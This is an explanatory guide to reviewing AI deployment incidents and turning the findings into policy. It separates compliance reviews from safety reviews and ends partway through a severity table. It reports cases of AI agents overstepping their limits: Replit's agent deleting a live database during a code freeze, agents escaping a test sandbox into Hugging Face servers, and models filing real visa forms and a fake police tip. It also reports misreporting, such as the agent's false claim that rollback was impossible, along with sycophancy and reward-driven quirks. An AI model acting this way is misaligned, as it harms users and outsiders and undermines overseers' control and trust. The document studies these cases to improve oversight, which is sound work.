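# How AI developers should review deployment incidents and turn the findings into policy

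## What a post-incident review is and what it is for

A post-incident review is an organised inquiry into what went wrong, why, and what should change. People working in aviation, medicine and the running of large websites used such reviews before AI companies did. GitLab's *Incident Review*, a page in the software company's public handbook, gives a typical purpose, which is to document the incident, understand its causes and make a repeat less likely or less damaging. GitLab also tells reviewers to look for how and why the incident happened rather than for someone to blame. A compliance review, which checks whether somebody broke a rule, is a separate process, and a serious incident may call for both.

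For an AI developer, an incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour, or the developer's handling of it, caused or contributed to harm or crossed a set limit. Under this definition, a company that mishandles a credible warning about a dangerous user has had an incident, even if its model worked exactly as designed. A near miss is an event that could readily have become an incident but did not. Near misses often arise from the same conditions as incidents and let developers learn about those conditions with far less harm, which is one reason to collect both. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) note in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that aviation, healthcare and industrial operations already collect both.

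### The Replit database deletion

A case from July 2025 illustrates the other terms. On Replit's platform, people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by operating other software. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was using the agent to build an app. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing could change without his permission. During the freeze, Fortune (2025) reported, the agent deleted the app's production database, which holds its live data, including records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to SaaStr's own account, the agent had already received eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back to an earlier state. He tried anyway, and the rollback worked.

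A contributing factor is a condition without which the event would have been less likely or less harmful. The largest one here was that Replit used the same database for experiments and for the live app. With separate databases, the same mistaken command would have destroyed only test data. The agent's false statement about rollback was also a contributing factor, though it played no part in the deletion. It nearly persuaded Lemkin that the data was gone for good, so the incident also included a near miss in which the data could have been permanently lost.

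A finding is a conclusion supported by stated evidence. "The agent could delete live data while working in development" is a finding because Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed it. Many headlines included the claim that the agent lied to cover its tracks, but that is not a finding. Masad gave a more mundane explanation in a post reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), saying that the agent had no access to the right internal documentation. Secondhand summaries are a poor basis for findings. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in an automated incident monitor, lists "permanent data loss", although Lemkin had already posted that the rollback succeeded.

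A corrective action is a change that someone makes because of a finding, such as a design change, a new rule, a test or training. Masad announced several within days, and SaaStr compared them with the problems it had encountered.

| Contributing factor | Replit's announced change |
|---|---|
| Experiments and the live app shared one database | Separate databases, with the agent confined to the development one by default |
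| The agent lacked Replit's documentation on backups | A compulsory search of that documentation |
| The agent wrongly ruled out recovery | One-click restore, and the same documentation search |
| Users could not discuss plans without risking live changes | A planning-only mode |
| The platform could not enforce a code freeze | None that SaaStr thought sufficient |

The main change has lasted. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can read a copy of the production database but cannot modify the original. It can still affect the production database indirectly, because changes it makes to the structure of the development database, including deleted tables, carry over when a user publishes a new version of the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. The company also released the planning mode as Plan Mode, according to PulseAugur's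 listing of its blog. Masad had also promised a postmortem, in a post quoted by NDTV, but Replit does not appear to have published one. Outsiders can therefore see what the company changed, but not the reasoning or evidence behind the changes or whether it found factors that Lemkin could not have seen.

The last term is the policy gap, a situation in which existing rules permitted, required or did not address the conduct that led to harm. The agent disobeyed a customer's instruction, but the shared database was Replit's standard design, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that any employee broke a company rule by shipping it. If Replit had asked only whether its staff followed policy, it could have found no violation, closed the matter and left other customers exposed to the same failure. Serious incidents in which all staff complied with the rules are the hardest for a developer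 to handle, because it can't respond in the usual way, by enforcing those rules.

### The steps of a review

A full review has seven steps.

1. Stop the harm. The developer withdraws a model, switches off a feature or suspends an account, usually before anyone knows the full cause. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the model's standing instructions about two days after completing the release, and the next day began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours.

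2. Preserve the evidence. Restoring an old version can wipe out the state that caused the trouble, and routine deletion removes logs. Ezell and colleagues ask developers to retain the prompts and outputs, any intermediate reasoning text, the record of the agent's tool use, and the exact model version and settings. They note that Anthropic's default was to keep inputs and outputs for 30 days, with longer periods for detected violations of its usage policies. A complaint that arrives in the sixth week may come too late.

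3. Reconstruct the sequence. Reviewers set out what happened and when, and what each person and system had to go on at that moment. Theories about the cause can wait, since an early favourite tends to decide which logs people bother to read.

4. Explain it. Here reviewers identify the contributing factors. Ezell and colleagues look for them in the way the developer built the system, in the circumstances of its use (including the tools it could reach), and in visible errors by the agent, such as overlooking or misreading information.

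5. Decide on changes. GitLab insists that repairing the immediate fault is rarely enough, and that the actions should also deal with whatever let that class of fault reach customers. If staff were slow to notice or to recover, GitLab treats the delay as a cause in its own right, with its own corrective action.

6. Check the changes. An action on a list may never happen, or may happen and fail. At Replit, a check could be as simple as ordering the agent, in a test app, to delete live data and confirming that the platform blocks the command.

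7. Publish. GitLab expects the public version to cover what happened, the impact, the cause and the prevention. It can leave out customer data and security details, which makes it a shorter document, "not a vaguer one".

The steps overlap in practice. OpenAI published a first notice about GPT-4o within days and a longer review on 2 May, in which it still called its account of the causes an early assessment. Publishing in stages helps users who need to know quickly, provided the developer later corrects any errors.

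### Four kinds of policy a developer can change

Some corrective actions, such as separating databases, are engineering changes, but many are changes to policy, meaning the written rules that govern a model, its users or the developer's own staff. An AI developer has four sets of these rules, and if reviewers amend the wrong one, the change can look sensible but have no effect.

A behaviour policy sets out how a model should act. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, a public document that developers and testers use as a standard when training and evaluating models. Among other things, it discourages sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

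Launch policy sets which tests a model or feature must pass before it reaches users, and who may hold it back. The GPT-4o incident exposed a gap in OpenAI's policy. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI released the update. A stricter paragraph on flattery in the Model Spec would have changed little, because the Model Spec already discouraged flattery and nothing in the launch process measured it. OpenAI rightly changed its launch policy instead, committing to treat behaviour problems, including personality and deception, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the metrics look good.

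Usage policy defines what users may do with a model, and enforcement rules set out how the developer detects violations and responds to them, with a warning, a refusal or a closed account. Enforcement depends on records, but OpenAI and Anthropic both offer approved customers agreements under which they store no data by default. Ezell and colleagues accept that a thorough investigation may then be impossible, and suggest being strict about who qualifies for these agreements.

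The fourth set of rules covers how staff respond to warnings. These rules specify who reads a report from a tester, a user or an automated monitor, how fast they must act, and who can stop a test or call the police. They often depend on a threshold, the written level of risk or evidence at which staff must take a particular action. Below the threshold, or where none exists, staff use their judgement, as OpenAI's did when they decided that the favourable figures outweighed the testers' unease.

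Replit's announced changes don't address most of this. They fix the product but include no rule about what an agent must demonstrate before the company lets it alter a customer's data.

### How an AI incident differs from a software outage

Much of any AI incident involves ordinary software. Replit's fix, for example, mainly concerned database permissions, which would be familiar to any engineer. The model is less familiar, and several assumptions behind a standard outage review don't hold for it.

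An engineer investigating an outage usually looks for the change that caused it, such as a faulty line of code or a bad setting, and reverses it. A model's behaviour can't be traced to a line of code in this way, because it comes from training, which adjusts a vast set of numbers so that outputs the developer rewards become more likely. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a harmless example in detail. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The company found that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Investigators then compared training outputs that did and did not mention such creatures, and found that the reward meant to encourage nerdiness had scored the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets they checked.

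That explained the Nerdy responses, but not why goblins also appeared in responses to users who had never chosen the personality. OpenAI concluded that the behaviour had spread in training, partly because it reused model-written text to train later models. It withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then and showed the same behaviour, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding product to suppress it. A reviewer can therefore find and remove the right cause and still see the behaviour in the next model.

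Sometimes an incident has no single cause that can be removed. OpenAI's early view of the GPT-4o update was that several changes, each beneficial when tested alone, may have made the model sycophantic when combined.

Most products also choose each word partly at random, so the same request can succeed one time and fail the next, and a failed attempt to reproduce an incident proves little. If a failure occurs in one run in a hundred and the runs are independent, a reviewer who repeats the request 100 times still has a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of seeing no failure. It takes about 300 runs for that chance to drop below 5%. The same arithmetic applies to checking a fix. This variation is also why Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to include the random seed and the "temperature", the setting that controls how much the outputs vary.

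Another difference is scale, since one model can serve a great many people and products at once. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when the sycophantic update went out, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which acknowledges that a single default personality could not suit them all. Products from different companies can also fail in similar ways. *Incident 1152*, the AI Incident Database's record of the Replit case, refers to a report from the same month that Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, had deleted a user's files. A single incident may also involve several companies. In a later case, which a customer described in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a coding tool from Cursor, running a model from Anthropic, deleted a database and its backups at the hosting company Railway in nine seconds. Each company involved in such an incident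 is likely to hold a different part of the record.

Finally, the model can describe its own actions, but the description may be wrong. When Lemkin questioned Replit's agent, it produced an apology for "a catastrophic failure on my part" and an explanation that it had panicked on seeing empty query results. News outlets repeated both as a confession. But the same agent had just given a confident and false account of the rollback system, and a language model can write a plausible explanation of its conduct without drawing on any record of what caused that conduct. The reasoning text that many models write before acting is better evidence because it comes before the event, though Ezell and colleagues caution that it does not always reflect the process behind the final action. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he now knew, he would have challenged the agent's statements. He could test the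 claim about rollback by trying one, but the claim of panic is much harder to test. A careful reviewer would record it as something the agent wrote and look for the cause elsewhere.

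## Compliance review and safety review

After a serious incident, managers want to know whether somebody broke a rule and how to stop it happening again. Both jobs rely on the same logs and most of the same witnesses, but aviation authorities separated them long ago, mainly because witnesses tend to hold back when their answers could get them punished. An engineer who fears losing her job may leave out the details that would prevent the next incident.

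### How the two reviews differ

| | Compliance review | Safety review |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did a person or team break a rule, law or commitment that applied at the time? | What conditions produced the event, and what would prevent another like it? |
| Evidence | Records and testimony about particular acts, set against the text of the rule | Anything that helps explain the event, including workload, design history, near misses and what staff believed |
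| Standard of proof | At least "more likely than not" | Enough support to justify a change |
| Who runs it | Legal, personnel or security staff, or outside lawyers | Safety staff and engineers who know the work but did not make the decisions under review |
| What witnesses risk | A warning, dismissal or legal action | Embarrassment, if the company keeps its promise not to punish |
| Product | A decision on each allegation, and any penalty | Findings and corrective actions |
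| When it may close | When reviewers have decided every allegation | When reviewers have explained the event and every corrective action has an owner |

Compliance reviews need a higher standard of proof than safety reviews because their mistakes can do more harm. If compliance reviewers wrongly conclude that an engineer ignored a procedure, she may lose her job. If safety reviewers wrongly list a confusing dashboard as a contributing factor, the company has only paid for a new dashboard. Safety reviewers can therefore act on factors that only probably contributed, but this makes their findings a poor basis for punishment. For example, a finding that a tester's inexperience probably contributed to an incident can justify changing the training, but not firing the tester.

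Deciding when to close a safety review is hard in practice because reviewers could look for contributing factors indefinitely, whereas a compliance review has a finite list of allegations. A safety review therefore needs a stopping rule. At GitLab, a review can close once its owner has finished the narrative and the analysis of causes, a team has taken on each corrective action, and a "Bar Raiser" has approved the result. Bar Raisers belong to a standing panel of experienced peers and ask hard questions that the owner has not thought of. None of the closing conditions depends on whether anyone broke a rule. GitLab expects reviewers to finish within five working days of the incident being resolved. That deadline suits an outage better than a behaviour that emerged from months of training.

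### One incident, reviewed twice

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that writes and sends email for small businesses. An automated monitor scores suspicious activity from 0 to 100. Company rules require staff to examine alerts scoring 80 or more within four hours and lower-scoring alerts within seven days. Staff need a manager's approval to examine a low-scoring alert out of turn.

On a Friday afternoon, the monitor gives a score of 74 to the account of a customer who is using the agent to write to elderly people while posing as their bank. A member of the enforcement team glances at the alert, thinks it looks serious, and puts it in the seven-day queue as the rules require. She reviews it on Wednesday and closes the account within minutes, but by then 31 people have sent the fraudster money.

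Compliance reviewers need about two days. They compare the rules with the score and the time stamps, and see that she examined the alert on the fifth day of seven and acted as soon as she had confirmed the fraud. They correctly record no violation and close the file.

The safety reviewers still have most of their work to do. They ask why such an obvious fraud scored only 74, and learn that the monitor judged each message separately. No single email looked much worse than clumsy marketing. The clearest sign of fraud was the 2,000 nearly identical emails to strangers, but the monitor did not count them. An engineer tells the reviewers that he chose the threshold of 80 two years earlier, when the team had three people and a lower threshold would have produced far more alerts than they could handle. The team has since tripled, but nobody has reconsidered the threshold. The woman who saw the alert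 says that she wanted to deal with it on Friday, but the manager who could approve that had gone home. Product staff add that a new customer could email any number of strangers on the first day.

All of these are contributing factors, and none is a violation. The company has a policy gap, because its rules required the delay during which people lost their money. Finding no violation is still useful to the safety reviewers, because it shows that staff followed the rules and that the rules themselves may be at fault.

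If she had forgotten the alert and examined it on the ninth day, compliance reviewers would have found a breach, and the company might have given her a warning and considered the matter settled. But the same 31 people would have lost their money by Wednesday, when she was still within the rules. Reviewers can miss a policy gap at least as easily when they find a violation as when they don't.

### How aviation keeps them apart

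Air accident investigators work under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, maintains the annex. Clause 3.1 makes prevention the sole objective of an investigation and adds that "it is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability" (reproduced in SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations*, 2022). Courts and regulators may still assign blame, but ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) requires them to do so in separate proceedings.

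Clause 5.12 of Annex 13 also bars states from releasing witness statements, cockpit voice recordings and similar records for purposes other than accident investigation, unless the competent authority decides that the value of disclosure outweighs the damage to future investigations. Pilots who talk to investigators therefore have strong but not absolute protection. *Accident Investigators Are the Guardians of Public Safety*, an article in the journal Air and Space Law, says investigators get the chance to review crucial evidence because they are independent and their purpose is not to assign blame.

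In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents, determines the probable cause and issues recommendations, but it cannot fine an airline or write a safety rule. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the rules, licenses pilots and aircraft, and punishes violations. Congress made the NTSB fully independent in 1975 because it had concluded that an agency could not credibly investigate accidents that its own rules or inspections might have contributed to. AI developers have the same problem on a smaller scale when the team that wrote a launch policy investigates a bad launch.

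The FAA and NTSB are only partly separate. They share many of the facts but make their decisions separately. FAA staff take part in NTSB investigations, and the FAA can open its own enforcement case over the same flight. Pilots can also appeal FAA penalties to the NTSB.

Congress also barred litigants from using any part of the NTSB Board's report on an accident as evidence in a civil suit for damages arising from that accident (49 U.S.C. § 1154). NTSB regulations distinguish these reports, which contain the Board's view of the cause, from its investigators' factual reports, which litigants can use. A victim's lawyer can therefore rely on the aircraft's recorded altitude but has to prove the cause independently. This lets the Board name a probable cause without in effect deciding who pays damages.

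The last part of the system protects people who report their own mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA jet descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The FAA then set up a national reporting scheme. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA began running the scheme in 1976. NASA removes names before it shares the reports.

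In return, the FAA offers limited immunity under its Advisory Circular 00-46. A pilot who reports within ten days of a violation, or of learning about it, can avoid a fine or suspension, although the FAA may still record the violation. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The pilot must also have no violation on record from the previous five years. Since accidents are excluded, the immunity mostly covers near misses and small breaches, which organisations otherwise rarely hear about.

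An AI developer can copy much of this in its own rules, but not the legal protection a statute provides. Its promise not to use a statement against an employee doesn't bind a court or a regulator, and the developer should tell witnesses so.

### Just culture

An organisation that protects witnesses still has to decide which conduct to punish. Safety specialists call making this decision openly and in advance "just culture". The best-known account of the idea is in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), by the British psychologist James Reason. He rejected both punishing every mistake and forgiving everything. In his view, staff report problems when they trust the organisation and know which conduct it punishes.

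David Marx, an American engineer and lawyer, developed the distinctions between error, risk-taking and recklessness that many hospitals and airlines now use. An error is an unintended slip or lapse, such as closing the wrong customer's account. Risk-taking, which Marx calls at-risk behaviour, is a choice whose danger the person does not see or wrongly thinks is justified. An example is skimming alerts without opening the emails because everyone does it to clear the queue. Recklessness is conscious disregard of a serious and unjustifiable risk. An employee is reckless if she knows that a customer is robbing pensioners and could stop it, but leaves it until Monday because she wants to go home.

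Marx would console the person who erred, coach the risk-taker and discipline the reckless employee. The response depends on the person's choice, not on the damage. A careless skim that does no harm deserves the same coaching as one that loses 31 people their savings. Companies find this hard to follow because the skim that does harm makes headlines, and the other may never be discovered.

To help classify a case, Reason adopted the substitution test from Neil Johnston, an aviation human-factors writer. Reviewers imagine replacing the person with a peer of similar training and experience who sees only what the person could see at the time. If the peer would probably have done the same, blaming the individual is pointless, and reviewers should look at the conditions instead. A developer can run the test in practice by mixing the original alert with a few dozen others and asking several colleagues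 to sort them without knowing which one ended badly. Hiding the outcome also limits hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an event as more foreseeable once its outcome is known.

If the whole team takes the same dangerous shortcut, any substitute would have taken it too, so the test shows only that singling out one employee would be unfair. The team still has to stop taking the shortcut.

Two incidents at Anthropic show how much the test depends on detail. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes problems with the practice tasks on which the company trains models. Staff were producing tasks faster than the company's systems could vet them, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct automated warnings as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic responded by tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.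 That makes sense if most reviewers would have made the same mistake under the old criteria. The pressure of work suggests they would have, but the company published no comparison of individual reviewers.

The other incident is harder to classify. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August disclosures, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old standing instructions let the agents it launched skip permission checks, and nobody was monitoring them. Staff discovered the problem when one of the agents deleted other jobs on the cluster, apparently by accident. If colleagues routinely worked from the same instructions, the employee passes the substitution test. If the employee knew that the instructions turned off the checks and continued anyway, the incident may fall into Marx's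 third category. Mowshowitz's account does not establish what the employee knew.

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot, doubts that such categories are enough on their own. In *Just Culture* (2007) he argued that recklessness is a judgment somebody makes about an act, rather than a property investigators simply discover in it. The manager who set the staffing level may judge a shortcut differently from the person who worked the shift. Dekker thinks who draws the line matters more than where it falls. He later favoured asking instead who was hurt, what they need, and who has a duty to provide it. A company still needs a line because it must decide whether an employee stays, but his criticism is a strong argument against letting that employee's own manager decide alone.

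### Do managers get off too lightly?

Critics of blameless review suspect that managers like it because it protects them. If every failure is blamed on "the system", the people who designed, funded and staffed that system don't have to answer for it. In the invented email case, a safety reviewer might write that the threshold was out of date and not mention a director who had twice refused to pay for a better monitor.

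In a 2009 New England Journal of Medicine article, the doctors Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost made a related complaint about front-line staff, arguing that hospitals had taken "no blame" too far. Some clinicians kept ignoring hand-washing rules after their hospitals had explained them and made them easy to follow, so the two doctors proposed penalties for repeat offenders.

Blamelessness applies to how safety reviewers treat witnesses, and it doesn't prevent a separate compliance review of anyone, including a director. But compliance reviews often can't hold managers to account, because many internal rules bind only junior staff. For example, a reviewer could find a director in breach for failing to revisit a threshold every year only if a rule had required it. A company that wants to hold its managers to account has to write duties for them before an incident.

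Safety reviewers can also record who made a decision without recommending a penalty. GitLab allows its reviews to refer to individuals and teams where this helps explain events. The engineering manager of the team that owns the failed service is responsible for completing the review, even if the team had no direct part in the incident, so managers can't leave the repair to whoever was on call.

Outsiders often ask who was responsible. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached real computer systems during security tests, Rep. Casar's office sent a letter asking whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them. If nobody was responsible, safety reviewers would treat that as a contributing factor. If someone was responsible but never looked at the logs, compliance reviewers would consider the case, and might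 well find that the person had many other duties.

The objection succeeds against a company that runs only blameless reviews. It is much weaker against one that also runs compliance reviews and applies both kinds to its senior staff. Abolishing blameless review would probably not help the critics, since the easiest person to blame is usually the last one who operated the system.

### Anthropic's missing filters

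Sometimes the organisation itself breaks the rules. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) included one such case, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) examined in detail. Anthropic uses automated filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, and first released models with these safeguards in May 2025. Until April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with its models and rate them. About 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic conceded that many vendors' screening could not have stopped even the less sophisticated of the attackers it worries about.

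The cause was a software flag that Anthropic had intended for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the people who would normally review suspicious chats received no records and had no way to notice that the blocking was off.

To find out whether anyone had misused the gap, Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, screen every message people had sent. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and 378 of the remaining 440 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the other 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk.

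That is reassuring about the 62 but less so about the red-teaming. Finding no problems in a random sample of 30 can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, that about one in eleven of the 378 was a problem. Anthropic acknowledged that a malicious person could probably have gotten a red-teaming job at a vendor. The Next Web also mentions no human check of the transcripts that Sonnet 5 passed as harmless.

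The public record contains almost nothing about individual fault. Neither The Next Web nor Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic found any employee at fault, or that it looked. Someone applied the flag to contractor traffic, but it is unknown whether that person broke a rule, misread one or followed a standard set-up guide. The company clearly fell short, because a safeguard it had said it was using did not cover a large group of users. Anthropic acknowledged this and corrected its February risk assessment from "very low" to "low" because the original had not considered these platforms at all.

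A safety review should involve the kind of thinking that led to that correction and to Anthropic's conclusion that the discovery implies "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Disciplining whoever applied the flag would not have contributed to either.

In a second incident on the same platforms, a few contractors clearly overstepped. They exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work, including the powerful Mythos Preview, which ran without biological filters for about two weeks of that time. An outsider tipped off Anthropic in April 2026, and the company contained the problem within 90 minutes. The compliance decision is easy, but safety reviewers still have to explain why this access remained possible for weeks and why an outsider noticed it before the company did.

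### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

A compliance review can also affect safety reviews unrelated to its allegations. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three AI safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigate, and Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for that investigation.

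The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. On 1 September the news site The Information described the design of a new OpenAI model, and OpenAI opened a leak inquiry. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The security staff suspected Ryan Greenblatt of passing on secrets. Greenblatt is an outside safety researcher whom METR had hired to help read the Hugging Face logs. The security staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to reporters.

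OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety advocacy. In a statement that Financial Express quoted in full, OpenAI's research leaders said the three had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the inquiry had uncovered a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. They said OpenAI forgives good-faith mistakes, encourages internal criticism and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

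The researchers deny leaking anything and say they never received a written explanation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says he had permission to discuss with Greenblatt his proposal for keeping models' reasoning visible, and had removed company secrets from it. Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she says, she reported it herself. The spokeswoman said the access was not a problem for OpenAI, so the reason for Wang's dismissal is unclear to outsiders.

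The dismissals could discourage staff from speaking up whether or not they were justified. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues say they are now afraid to talk to outside evaluators or raise safety concerns. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the researchers blamed fear and unclear rules. OpenAI, in contrast, says that open arguments take place there every day. Both sides have an interest in their version, and neither has published anything like a staff survey. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz observed that most outside commentators believed the researchers, while people at OpenAI had not commented, which could reflect agreement with the company, caution or fear.

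Even if OpenAI is right about every breach, the dismissals seem likely to discourage some employees from talking to evaluators. Employees who know only that a dismissed colleague used the wrong channel to talk to evaluators, and did something else unspecified, can't tell exactly what to avoid and may decide that it's safest to talk to evaluators as little as possible. The researchers say that OpenAI was inventing its procedures during the Hugging Face investigation, whereas OpenAI calls its policies clear. The substitution test would help here. If other staff who dealt with METR also used Signal, the company had a problem with its rules as well as with three employees. OpenAI could publish the rule and the type of conduct that broke it without revealing secrets about its models.

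### A workable order for running both

A developer can run both reviews without losing candour or discipline if it decides how the reviews will work before an incident and tells staff in writing.

1. Preserve the evidence once. Logs, model versions, messages on company systems and the rules in force go into a single store that both teams can read. Neither team should control what the other sees there.

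2. Decide whether there are signs of deliberate harm, concealment or recklessness. A senior person outside both teams should do this within a day or two, on the records alone. Without such signs, safety reviewers interview first, while memories are fresh. With them, compliance reviewers take priority for the people concerned, and the safety reviewers carry on with everyone else. US law has a similar arrangement, in which the NTSB's investigation normally comes first but gives way to the FBI if an accident looks like an intentional crime.

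3. Tell each witness which review the interview is for, who will read the notes and what protection applies. Employees who must answer compliance questions on pain of dismissal should not have to guess whether a friendly conversation about causes is part of the same process. Police forces have had to deal with a sharper form of this problem, in the statements they compel from officers.

4. Run the reviews in parallel with different people. If the company is too small for two teams, it should bring in an outsider for the compliance review, which needs less knowledge of the technology.

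5. Treat "no violation" as information for the safety reviewers. The compliance team should hand over its conclusion with a note on whether the rule was clear and whether people could realistically follow it.

6. Decide on discipline last, using the compliance evidence alone. Someone outside the employee's chain of command should apply the substitution test and give the employee written reasons.

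The reviews can share some material freely, but other material has to stay where it is.

| Material | From safety to compliance | From compliance to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Logs, rules and the basic timeline | Yes | Yes |
| Interview notes | No, apart from the exception below | Only if the witness agrees |
| Drafts and theories about causes | No | No |
| Conclusion on whether anyone broke a rule | Safety reviewers do not make one | Yes, in writing |
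| Final findings | Yes, but not as proof of misconduct | Yes, without personal details |

The exception is when a witness reveals deliberate harm or an ongoing danger. Safety reviewers must report such disclosures, and must tell witnesses this before the interview starts. They should share only what is necessary, so that the compliance team has to gather its own evidence.

Under these restrictions, a safety interview will occasionally contain the only evidence that somebody behaved badly, and the company won't be able to use it. The FAA accepts a similar loss when it waives a pilot's suspension in exchange for a report, on the theory that the pilot wouldn't have filed the report without the waiver.

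## Deciding which events to review and how soon

A developer can't fully review every odd thing its models do, so someone has to choose which events to review, often within hours and before anyone knows the cause. Two cases that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October 2026 show why this choice is hard.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which a model had to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. The department counted 20 visa applications from Anthropic's tests, all incomplete, and processed none of them.

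In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached a Philadelphia police page asking for information about a murder and submitted an invented tip that included the words "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area" (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*). A spam filter caught the tip before homicide investigators saw it, according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026).

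Anthropic wrote that the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact". That seems accurate, but a developer that reviewed only harmful events would have ended both reviews at that point.

### What should trigger a full review

Five triggers cover most of the events a developer needs to review: actual harm, potential harm, novelty, recurrence and a dismissed warning. Any one of them should be enough to start a review.

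Actual harm is the easiest trigger to define. The rule might list any injury, any entry into an outsider's computer system, and any loss of data or money above a set amount. Staff must be able to apply the rule without knowing the cause. The *AI incident response guidebook* (2026) from In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, warns that understanding why an AI system failed can take weeks. Staff therefore can't rely on a trigger such as "the model, not the user, was at fault" on the first day.

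Staff judge potential harm by asking what would have happened with slightly worse luck. They should count a safeguard only if the developer put it there and had reason to trust it. The spam filter in Philadelphia belonged to the police, and nothing suggests that Anthropic's test relied on it. Without the filter, detectives might have wasted days on the tip or questioned an innocent person.

A new kind of event deserves a full review even if it did little damage, because the people who wrote the company's rules probably didn't consider it. By the tenth such event, it is no longer new, and it is more useful to ask why it keeps happening.

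A developer should track both the number of recurring events and their rate per thousand runs. If use of a model doubles and the number of bad events doubles too, the model probably hasn't changed, but twice as many people may be affected. If the rate rises, something about the model or its surroundings has probably changed. A single repeat after a corrective action should trigger a full review, since either the earlier review missed something or the fix failed.

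The last trigger is a warning that someone received but did not act on. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had such a case in 2026, though it did not involve AI. A contractor had posted dozens of the agency's internal credentials on the code-sharing site GitHub, where they stayed public for almost six months. KrebsOnSecurity's *Lessons Learned from CISA's Recent GitHub Leak* (2026) quotes a researcher at the security firm GitGuardian who said that nine automated alerts went unanswered. CISA acknowledged in its postmortem that its channels for outside reports were poorly defined. The unanswered alerts would have justified a full review even if nobody had used the credentials, because warnings of the next leak could have been missed in the same way.

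Staff correctly dismiss many warnings, so a dismissal alone shouldn't trigger a review. The company should review a dismissal if the predicted event then happens or a later check shows that the warning was right. The company needs a record of who dismissed each warning and why.

### A severity scale that includes near misses

The triggers determine whether an event gets a full review, and its severity level helps determine how soon. The scale below is one workable version, with suggested deadlines for starting a review. Legal reporting deadlines are separate.

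| Level | Harm that happened, or readily could have | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
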